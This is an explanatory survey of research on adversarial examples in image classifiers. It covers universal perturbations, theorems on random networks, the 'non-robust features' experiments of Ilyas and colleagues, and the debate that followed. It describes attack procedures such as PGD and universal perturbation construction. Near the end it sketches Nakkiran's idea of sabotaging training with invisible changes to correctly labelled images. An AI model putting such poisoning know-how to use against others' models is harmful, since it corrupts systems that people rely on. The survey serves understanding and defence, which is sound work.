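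Tanay and Griffin offered tilting in deep networks only as a hypothesis, but it has some indirect support. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. If so, the adversarial changes that remain should run along directions in which real images vary. It reports that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the set of natural images, and closer still when training used a stronger attack. This result could also follow from other explanations of adversarial training.

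### One change that works on most images

For a linear classifier, ε·sign(w) doesn't depend on the image, so a single change shifts every image's score in the same direction. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports something similar in deep networks. The researchers started with a change of zero and went through a set of ImageNet photographs one at a time. Whenever the current change failed to flip a photograph's label, they added the smallest further change that would flip it, then trimmed the result to fit the size limit.

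Each change was built from 10,000 photographs and tested on 50,000 others. When no pixel value could move by more than 10 steps out of 255, a single fixed change altered the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the test photographs, depending on the network. For one network, a change built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, altered the labels of more than 30%.

A change made for one of the six networks altered between 39% and 74% of another's labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) notes that universal changes generally transfer better than those made for a single image, and that one method, Fast Feature Fool, builds them without a dataset. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted version as one small change that makes a network assign a large set of images to a class the attacker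 chooses.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a universal change with an L2 size of 2,000 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They estimated that the best universal change would have to be about 20,000, roughly as large as a random one, if the boundary near each photograph faced in an unrelated direction. To find out what the photographs had in common, they computed the shortest label-flipping change for each of many photographs and looked for a small set of directions that would account for most of these changes. A random combination of the 100 most important directions, out of roughly 150,000, altered 38% of the labels on new photographs, compared with 10% for a fully random change of the same size.

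So the sensitive directions near different photographs overlap heavily, but there are many of them. Five universal changes for the same network were nearly at right angles to each other. Further training the network on images with such changes added lowered the success rate of a new universal change from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the process didn't lower it further.

Shared directions fit the linear account, where the gradient is similar from one image to the next. They also fit boundary tilting, because the directions in which photographs hardly vary are the same for every photograph. They would appear too if networks relied on common patterns that predict the label. Universal changes are therefore poor evidence for choosing between these explanations.

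Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that different networks share directions because each resembles the linear classifier one would get from the same training data. They gave a linear classifier adversarial MNIST digits made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. But an RBF network, which is far from linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time, so linearity can explain only part of the agreement.

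### Networks with random weights

Studying untrained networks with random weights is one way to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. These networks have no useful accuracy, so an adversarial example here means a nearby input for which the output changes sign.

The benchmark is a random linear function, w·x. The distance from an image x to its boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is typically about ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so the distance is about 1.8% of ‖x‖. If the pixel values are around 0.5, the distance is also about 0.5, which is the standard L2 budget for perturbations.

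Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that random fully connected ReLU networks behave in much the same way. If the depth is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others, then with high probability a single step along the gradient, with length of order ‖x‖/√n, flips the sign of the network's output. The constant in this bound grows with depth. This happens because the gradient hardly changes over a fairly large ball around x, even though the function has many linear pieces. Depth has to be limited because a random network that is deep enough computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial examples.

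Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they apply the same small filters at every position in the image, which leaves far fewer independent random weights. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, treated the input as a grid of positions with d numbers, or channels, at each. His theorem for odd activations, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), requires d to be even and the distribution of the first layer's random filters to be unchanged by rotation. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the first layer's. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the output at x is exactly zero or its sign flips somewhere within a distance of

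τ · ‖x‖ / √(d − 2)

The proof rotates the list of channels the same way at every position. Since the filters are equally likely in any orientation, testing a fixed image on a random network is equivalent to testing a randomly rotated image on a fixed network. Odd activations make the output for −x the negative of the output for x, so positive and negative outputs are equally common among the rotated images. Daniely used concentration of measure, which implies that nearly every rotation is close to some member of any set containing a substantial fraction of all rotations. Almost every rotated image is therefore near one whose output has the opposite sign. He proved a similar result for ReLU networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights, provided the number of channels in every layer, including the input, grows faster than the logarithm of the input's size. Neither proof shows how to find the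 adversarial example.

The distance depends on the number of channels, not the number of pixels. For a probability of one half, τ has to be about 6.7. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10% of the image's length would then take about 4,400 channels in the worst case, while a colour photograph has three.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of values in the input. This matches the linear benchmark, and one gradient step finds the adversarial example with probability at least 95%. They assumed Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers, input values no larger than 1 and mostly not close to 0, and a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU. They also required that the number of channels not increase much from layer to layer and always be at least a constant times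 the logarithm of the number of positions.

Daniely and Mehalel's proof establishes three facts that hold with high probability. The output at x has absolute value at most a, for some constant a. The gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. If the output is negative, following the gradient uphill flips the sign in the same way. The hard part is showing that a random convolution doesn't stretch any input by more than a constant factor. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies, which a convolution handles separately, and each piece is then small enough for standard results on random matrices to apply.

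Ordinary image classifiers don't clearly meet these conditions, even before training. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 positions, and the natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 7. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so three colour channels may be too few. The CIFAR-10 networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained also go from 3 channels to 64 in the first layer, which is a large increase. Their result covers ReLU networks of this kind, but it describes the size of the gradient and doesn't prove that the output changes sign at a nearby input.

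### From random weights to trained ones

If networks are sensitive before training, then sensitivity alone is not evidence that a network has learned brittle but useful patterns, because an untrained network hasn't learned any patterns. This weakens the argument that adversarial examples show that networks learn non-local features. It also leaves us to explain why ordinary training doesn't remove the initial sensitivity.

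But we can't use the theorems to determine how much of the original sensitivity remains after training. They assume that the weights are independent of the data, and training makes the weights depend on it. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for that reason.

Training can remove the sensitivity in simple cases. In Tanay and Griffin's original black-and-white problem, a random linear function would typically change sign after an L2 change of about 0.8 to an image with a white half, while the trained classifier needs a change of about 35. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, however, the √n growth that theory predicts for untrained networks remained after ordinary training. So some of the sensitivity in real classifiers is probably left over from their random start, or at least has the same form.

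Transfer is hard to explain this way. When n is large, two independent random linear functions have weights that are almost at right angles, so a change made for one affects the other about as much as random noise does. The same should be roughly true of random networks that are nearly linear. But trained networks share many of their sensitive directions, even when their designs and random starts differ. This overlap requires a common cause, which independent random weights can't provide. The most obvious candidate is the training data.

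## Features that predict the label but can be reversed by small changes

If training images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, different networks could become sensitive to changes in the same directions. Training for accuracy would lead any network to use these patterns, so a change that reversed them would fool many networks at once.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which some features predict the label but can be reversed by small changes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature equals ηy, where η is a small number, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

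With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature does. If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, a small change compared with the noise in each feature, the signal in the average becomes −0.03 and its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. Reversing the strong feature takes a change of more than 1.

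Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this trade-off on their problem. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is r, its accuracy under the attack is at most 19r, so a classifier that is 99% accurate without the attack is at most 19% accurate with it. More training data wouldn't raise this limit. For photographs, though, the measured gaps between CIFAR-10 classes suggest that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Ordinary training could still produce one that depends on weak patterns.

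### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into general definitions and tested it on photographs. They define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 over the data. A measure of how furry the image looks would count. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the definitions are:

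- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least γ when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for every image.
- It is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

When an attacker perturbs the input, a useful non-robust feature points to the wrong class on average. A feature that is robust for one perturbation budget can be non-robust for a larger one.

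For a linear feature, a·x divided by its standard deviation s, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a simple formula:

correlation under attack = correlation without attack − ε · ‖a‖∗ / s

Here ‖a‖∗ is the most that a size-1 change to x can move a·x. It equals the sum of the absolute values of a's entries when the change is measured in the L∞ norm, and a's Euclidean length when it is measured in the L2 norm.

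In the problem above, the average of the weak features has s = √(0.03² + 0.01²) = 0.0316, so its correlation with the label is 0.03/0.0316, or 0.95. This makes it more useful on ordinary data than the strong feature, whose correlation is 0.90. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.06 lowers the average's correlation by 0.06/0.0316 = 1.90, which exactly reverses it to −0.95. The same attack lowers the strong feature's correlation only to 0.84.

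In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends on how well this sum agrees with the label, so a feature's robustness doesn't affect the loss. Adversarial training penalises heavy weights on features that an attack can reverse, such as the average.

Goh also found that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The earlier classifier u + 20v is an example, where u gives the class and v is tiny random noise. Changes of up to 0.06 in the L∞ norm can lower its correlation with the label from 0.98 to −0.25. All its usefulness comes from u, and all its fragility from v. The definitions alone therefore can't distinguish a classifier that relies on a non-robust feature to predict the label from one that is merely sensitive to it, so Ilyas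 and colleagues' argument depends on their experiments.

### Training images that make ordinary training more robust

Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with a network trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. The last layer of such a network only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before it, so they treated those numbers as the features that the robust network uses. They then built a new training set:

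1. Take a training image x with label y.
2. Pick another training image at random, ignoring its label.
3. Change the second image's pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its robust features are close to those of x.
4. Store the result with the label y.

Features that the robust network doesn't use should stay roughly as they were in the randomly chosen image, so they shouldn't predict the label y. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't guarantee this, because they couldn't list those features.

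They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second set of images using an ordinary network's features.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
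| Ordinary, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network never trained on adversarial examples, yet it was far more robust than the first. The results were similar when Ilyas and colleagues started the construction from random noise instead of a second photograph. Stronger attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered robust accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

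This result is evidence against blaming adversarial examples entirely on the architecture, the training method or the random starting weights, since a network can have all three and still become partly robust. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a counterexample to any claim that a standard part of training causes vulnerability regardless of the data.

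The robustness is limited, though. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy at the larger budget of 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The method also needs a robust network to begin with, so it can't replace adversarial training.

The images in the control set mostly look like the randomly chosen photographs they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of the original test images correctly. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images don't simply encode the first network's weights.

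### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues built two more training sets, keeping the changes to each photograph small enough that its visible content stayed the same. They trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training image. They then ran PGD for 100 steps to make the network output the target, limiting the change to an L2 norm of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and stored the altered image with the target as its label.

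In one set, the target was drawn at random from all the classes, so it occasionally matched the true class. In the other, a fixed permutation gave each class the label of the next one in the list. Every cat in CIFAR-10 is therefore labeled "deer", and every deer is labeled "dog".

They trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet that has nine broad groups of animals, with an L2 budget of 3.

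| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On restricted ImageNet, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dog breeds or close relatives. But a network couldn't learn to always answer "dog" from either altered set, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common, and in the permuted set every dog image has a label other than "dog".

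Crawford and colleagues found the same effect with both kinds of target. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five sets of medical images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. On tissue slides, the new network's accuracy was 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays it was 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. (These figures weight every class equally.)

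### Why the permuted labels are the stronger test

With random targets, a network might still learn from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attacker can move by only 0.1. If the images get random labels and the attacker pushes each one towards its label, cats labelled "cat" have a value of 1.1 and dogs labelled "cat" have −0.9. The average value is then 0.1 for the label "cat" and −0.1 for the label "dog".

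That correlation is weak, but it is in the right direction. A simple classifier could learn that positive values mean "cat", and it would then label every ordinary photograph correctly. It would have learned a robust feature from small perturbations, without any non-robust feature being present.

Permuted labels prevent this. If every cat has the label "dog" and every dog has the label "cat", the attack moves the cats from 1 to 0.9 and the dogs from −1 to −0.9. The classifier learns that positive values mean "dog" and gets every ordinary photograph wrong. Any other feature too robust for the attack to reverse also makes wrong answers more likely. To score well on the original test images, the network must learn from features that the attack did reverse.

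Ilyas and colleagues checked which features the CIFAR-10 networks had learned by comparing their predictions with both the true and permuted labels. The network in the table above matched the true labels on 43.7% of test images and the permuted labels on 16.2%. It had therefore learned more from the tiny perturbations than from the visible animals and vehicles, even though both predicted its training labels.

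When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network matched the true labels on 5.8% of images and the permuted labels on 65.5%. These perturbations evidently contained little that predicted the target class, so the new network learned from the visible content. With random targets, perturbations from the adversarially trained network still gave 25.2% accuracy, well above chance. Some of that accuracy probably came from robust features, a problem the permuted set avoids.

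The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks trained on random and permuted targets scored 55% and 44%, respectively.

### What the perturbations contain

The permuted result shows that a perturbation too small to notice can carry information that a network can use to classify new, unaltered images correctly. The argument from sensitivity alone did not show this. If the attack on a network worked only through noise, like v in the classifier u + 20v, a second network could learn to match that noise to the target labels, but this would not help it classify new photographs. Boundary tilting along useless directions can't produce 43.7% accuracy by itself either.

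The 43.7% measures what a second network learned from one set of perturbations while the images' visible content pushed it toward wrong answers. It does not measure how much of the first network's accuracy, or any ordinary network's, depends on non-robust features.

Not every adversarial example has to contain useful information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some from which networks learn nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to rule out adversarial examples that come from flaws in a particular network. They claim that other adversarial examples would remain even if those flaws were fixed.

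A "useful" feature here is also one that helps predict labels for images from the same source. On ordinary tissue slides, Mouton and colleagues' standard network scored 88.55% and their adversarially trained network scored 76.08%. After the researchers blurred the slides, added noise or altered them in other ways, the standard network averaged 24.89% and the adversarially trained one averaged 45.78%. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks even on some unaltered photographs.

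Theory now partly explains why networks can learn from labels that look wrong. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* finds that, for networks with one hidden layer trained on mutually orthogonal images, even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano and colleagues proved a similar result for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. Under their assumptions, a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples gives the same answers as one trained on clean, correctly labelled images. The generality of this result makes the experiments less surprising, but it also suggests that they may reveal as much about how networks store what they learn as about photographs.

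### Why the same perturbation fools several networks

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that their weak features would explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Every accurate classifier on their problem has to use those features in the same direction, so the same shift against the label fools every such classifier. Ilyas and colleagues extended this explanation to photographs. If non-robust features are part of the data, two networks trained on separate samples of that data will tend to learn similar ones. This would account for the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, and for the overlapping adversarial directions that Tramèr's team measured.

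To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks with five architectures on the permuted CIFAR-10 set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They reasoned that an architecture that learns a lot from these perturbations tends to pick up the same features as a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 should then easily fool ordinary networks with that architecture.

As predicted, architectures that scored higher after training on the permuted set were fooled more often by transferred examples. The pattern also held when a transferred example counted as a success only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label.

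Five architectures are a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could affect both measurements. Nakkiran's perturbations add useful evidence because he designed them not to transfer and networks couldn't learn a good classifier from them. Engstrom and colleagues found that these perturbations fell on the same trend line as the five architectures.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD examples transferred weakly between ordinary networks but more strongly between adversarially trained ones. If shared non-robust features were the only cause of transfer, we would expect the opposite, because adversarial training discourages networks from using those features. Adversarially trained networks may have fewer sensitive features left and share more of them, but the size of the transfer effect depends on more than the data.

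### Two distances in a Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input x comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred at yμ, with its shape described by the matrix Σ. The two classes therefore have opposite centres and the same shape. If the coordinates vary independently, Σ amounts to a list of their variances.

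Ordinary training here means finding the μ and Σ that make the data most probable. With enough data it finds the true values, and the resulting classifier is

label = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

For independent coordinates, this multiplies each coordinate by its class mean, divides by its variance and adds up the results. A coordinate with a small variance can therefore get a very large weight.

Suppose two coordinates have means of 1 and 0.2 and variances of 1 and 0.01. The second mean is smaller, but it is two standard deviations from zero, while the first is only one. The first coordinate alone gives the right label 84.1% of the time, and the second alone does so 97.7% of the time. The combined classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, and the classifier is 98.7% accurate.

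An attacker with an L2 budget counts a change of 0.1 as the same size in either coordinate. Relative to the spread of the data, it is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first coordinate and a whole one in the second. The distance that counts in standard deviations is called the Mahalanobis distance:

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a change is small in L2 but large in Mahalanobis distance.

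One of their theorems gives the cost of this mismatch. The attacker pays a penalty for larger changes, whose strength is a number C. (The theorem prints the penalty as proportional to the length of the change, but the proof uses the squared length.) Apart from a constant factor, the attack raises the loss by

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of coordinates and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the two distances then agree up to a scale. In the example, C = 200 gives an increase of 3.01. If both coordinates had a variance of 0.505, which keeps the total the same, it would be only 0.04.

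This loss measures how poorly a point fits the cloud for its class. The formula doesn't include the class centres, so the theorem doesn't directly measure how many labels flip.

Another theorem describes what adversarial training learns. It still finds the true μ, but it replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. Adding a multiple of I raises every variance, and it makes the biggest relative difference to the small ones. The theorem guarantees this formula only for sufficiently small budgets, but it also holds in the example with λ = 5, which corresponds to an L2 budget of about 0.43:

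| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variances | 1 and 0.01 | 1.37 and 0.25 |
| Weights | 1 and 20 | 0.73 and 0.80 |
| Accuracy without attack | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy under the worst L2 change of 0.43 | 5% | 72% |
| Angle between the weights and the line joining the class centres | 76° | 36° |

In the fourth row, under ordinary training, the score of a +1 point averages 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, with a standard deviation of 2.24. The attack can lower the score by 0.43 times the length of the weight vector, or about 8.6. This brings the average down to −3.6 and leaves only about 5% of points on the correct side of zero. Adversarial training prevents most of this damage by treating the second coordinate as if it were much noisier than it is, but this lowers ordinary accuracy by 10 percentage points.

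The last row illustrates a third theorem, about the class centres that give the largest angle between the weights and the line joining the centres. Adversarial training brings the weights closer to that line even for these centres. For the variances in this example, the largest possible angle falls from 79° to 44°.

The large angle resembles Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, but here a useful direction causes the tilt. The second coordinate predicts the label better than the first, and if its class mean were zero, its weight would also be zero and the boundary wouldn't tilt. The model therefore shows how useful features can make a classifier sensitive to small input changes, but it leaves out the sensitivity to useless directions that real networks may also have.

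Results on Gaussian data don't always carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a two-class Gaussian problem on which a classifier can reach perfect accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data, leaving almost all of the points effectively mislabelled. This doesn't happen on CIFAR-10.

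## Whether these features belong to the data or to the classifier

The permuted-label experiment shows that perturbations too small to notice can teach a new network to classify real photographs. But a trained network produced those perturbations, so it isn't clear whether the information in them belongs to photographs in general or to the way that network processes them. Better training might remove the sensitivity if it comes from flaws in particular networks, but if it comes from patterns that really do predict the label, training any model only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

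Engstrom and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, describe two possible worlds. In World 1, a network gives a large weight to a quantity that doesn't help classify new photographs, and an attacker only has to nudge it. In World 2, the attacker reverses patterns that do help classify new photographs. This is the earlier distinction between sensitivity and reliance. The second network's 43.7% accuracy on real photographs is evidence for World 2, though the team acknowledges that only some architectures may be able to learn these patterns.

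The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results, and in August 2019 it published six comments with replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the main result. No attempt to reproduce the experiments failed, so researchers argued mostly about what the results meant.

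### Robust features that leak in

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much of the random-target result comes from robust features that the attack pushes slightly towards the target. Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The effect of the worst possible change on a linear feature has an exact formula, so Goh could prove, without searching for that change, that these features withstand L2 changes of 0.25.

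Goh then trained a linear classifier on the altered images, using only those ten numbers per image. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so robust features explain some of the result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the figure for the ImageNet animals. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so robust features explain a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. Deeper robust features might explain more.

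With permuted targets, where robust features point to the wrong answer, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the permuted experiment.

### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing useful

Nakkiran suspected that the changes ordinary PGD makes to an image partly reflect features of the data and partly exploit quirks of the one network under attack. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog "plane". Planes usually appear against the sky, so the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, and any network that associates blue with planes could learn from this.

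To isolate the quirks, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starts. He then searched for a change that makes this sum small:

L(f, x′, target) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term is small when the attacked network f gives the target label, and the second is small when the ten extra networks still give the correct label y. He tested the resulting perturbations on a newly trained network not used in the search, and used them to repeat the permuted-label experiment.

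| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a new network | Second network's match with true labels | Second network's match with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

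The new perturbations fool the network they target almost every time but rarely work on another. A second network trained on the perturbed images, with the first network's wrong labels, learns to match those labels to the visible content of the pictures, so it misclassifies nearly every real test image. World 1 adversarial examples therefore exist near almost every CIFAR-10 image, within the same size limit as ordinary adversarial perturbations. A network that did not use shared non-robust features could still be easy to fool.

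Engstrom and colleagues accept this, since their argument needs only some adversarial examples to come from useful features. Nakkiran also had to add a term to the search to find these examples, because plain PGD, which targets only one network, produces changes that fool others too. The extra term rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in the correct label, so as well as removing the shared part, it may add faint features of the original class. These would push the second network further towards the permuted labels, so the 2.5% could understate the useful features in the perturbations.

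Nakkiran's PGD results also qualify the original finding. Ilyas and colleagues' network agreed with the true labels far more often than with the permuted ones, but in Nakkiran's L∞ version the network agreed more often with the permuted labels (40.4% against 23.7%), which means it relied more on the visible content. Networks can learn from the perturbations in both cases, but whether they rely on them more than on visible objects depends on the set-up.

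Nakkiran also pointed out a way to sabotage training. In the permuted set, pictures of cats are perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer", and the second network learns from them to recognize real deer. Because the label names are arbitrary, an attacker could keep the correct label "cat" on the same perturbed pictures, and the network would learn to call real deer "cat". By this reasoning, invisible changes to correctly labelled training images could make a network give the attacker's chosen wrong label 43.7% of the time.

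### A definition that fits every dataset

Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous", because every dataset has such features. Given any robust feature f that predicts the label, such as the overall brightness of pictures that are either nearly black or nearly white, we can define f′ to equal f on every picture that can occur and −f on every other picture. The two features agree on all real data, so f′ is just as useful. But if an attacker can always turn a real picture into an impossible one with a small change, the sign of f′ flips, and f′ counts as non-robust even though defining it reveals nothing about the pictures.

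The definition covers all functions of an image, including ones that no classifier would compute. The claim is therefore informative only with evidence that real networks use non-robust features and that the features' usefulness doesn't come from a robust part inside them.

Goh looked for features that were both useful and non-robust in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. Goh split the images into independent directions of variation, from broad patterns to fine detail, and measured how useful and how robust each one was. The fine-detail directions were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust. Goh could construct such a feature in two ways. One was to add up many non-robust directions that each predict the label weakly, as in Tsipras and colleagues' problem with 10,000 weak features. The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with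 a non-robust, useless one, as described earlier.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition doesn't separate these cases, but argued that the permuted-label experiment does, because the useful part of the mixture would stay attached to the wrong label. Goh called finding a better definition an open problem.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Perhaps the perturbations matter less than the network that assigned the labels. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and discarded those it labeled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

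In a similar experiment, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to assign digit labels to photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels then correctly classified 91.04% of real digits.

He interprets these results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels reflect what the first network has learned. If it associates green backgrounds with frogs, for example, it may mislabel a horse in a field as "frog". A second network trained on many such mistakes will also associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

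Engstrom and colleagues gave this frog example and said it fits their account. The second network has a different architecture, so it can't have copied the first network's weights. It must have learned the same features, and these had to be useful on real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to Nakkiran's perturbations. The labels in his training set match the attacked network's outputs almost perfectly, but the second network doesn't learn to classify as the attacked network does, so matching a network's outputs isn't enough for this kind of learning.

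One of Wallace's examples is harder to fit into World 2. He scattered 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label and trained a small network to fit them all. He then made adversarial examples from the points and trained a new network on those that fooled the first, labeled with the first network's wrong answers. The new network gave the original labels for 23 of the 32 points, where random guessing would average 16. Because the original labels had no pattern, the new network can only have recovered the first network's boundary around its training points.

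However, Wallace tested the new network on the same 32 points that the first one had memorised. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, neither network had trained on the test photographs. The information passed from the first network to the second had to predict the labels of unfamiliar photographs, which a memorised boundary can do only if it follows some real pattern. In that statistical sense, the useful features are in the data. But Wallace's example shows that a second network can learn from adversarial perturbations even when the data contain no useful features.

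### What a perturbation contains in a simple network

For some simple networks, it is possible to write out the perturbation exactly. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* considers a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The training images x₁, …, x_N must be nearly at right angles to one another, and training must run for a very long time. An earlier theorem shows that the network then labels a new image z by the sign of

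S(z) = λ₁y₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + λ₂y₂⟨x₂, z⟩ + … + λ_N y_N⟨x_N, z⟩

Here ⟨x, z⟩ means multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results, and the weights λ are positive. The network's output is in effect a vote among the training images, in which images more similar to the input count for more.

The gradient of S is the same everywhere, so the best L2 attack towards a target label t (+1 or −1) is also the same for every image, apart from its sign:

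perturbation = ε · t · (λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N) / (length of that sum)

This is a faint blend of all the training images from one class minus all those from the other. It contains information about the classes because it is made of the training images, though it may look like noise.

Now train a second network on the perturbed images with their target labels t₁, …, t_N. If the perturbed images are still nearly at right angles, this network labels z by the sign of

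[ λ′₁t₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + … + λ′_N t_N⟨x_N, z⟩ ] / (λ′₁ + … + λ′_N) + ε · S(z) / (length of the sum above)

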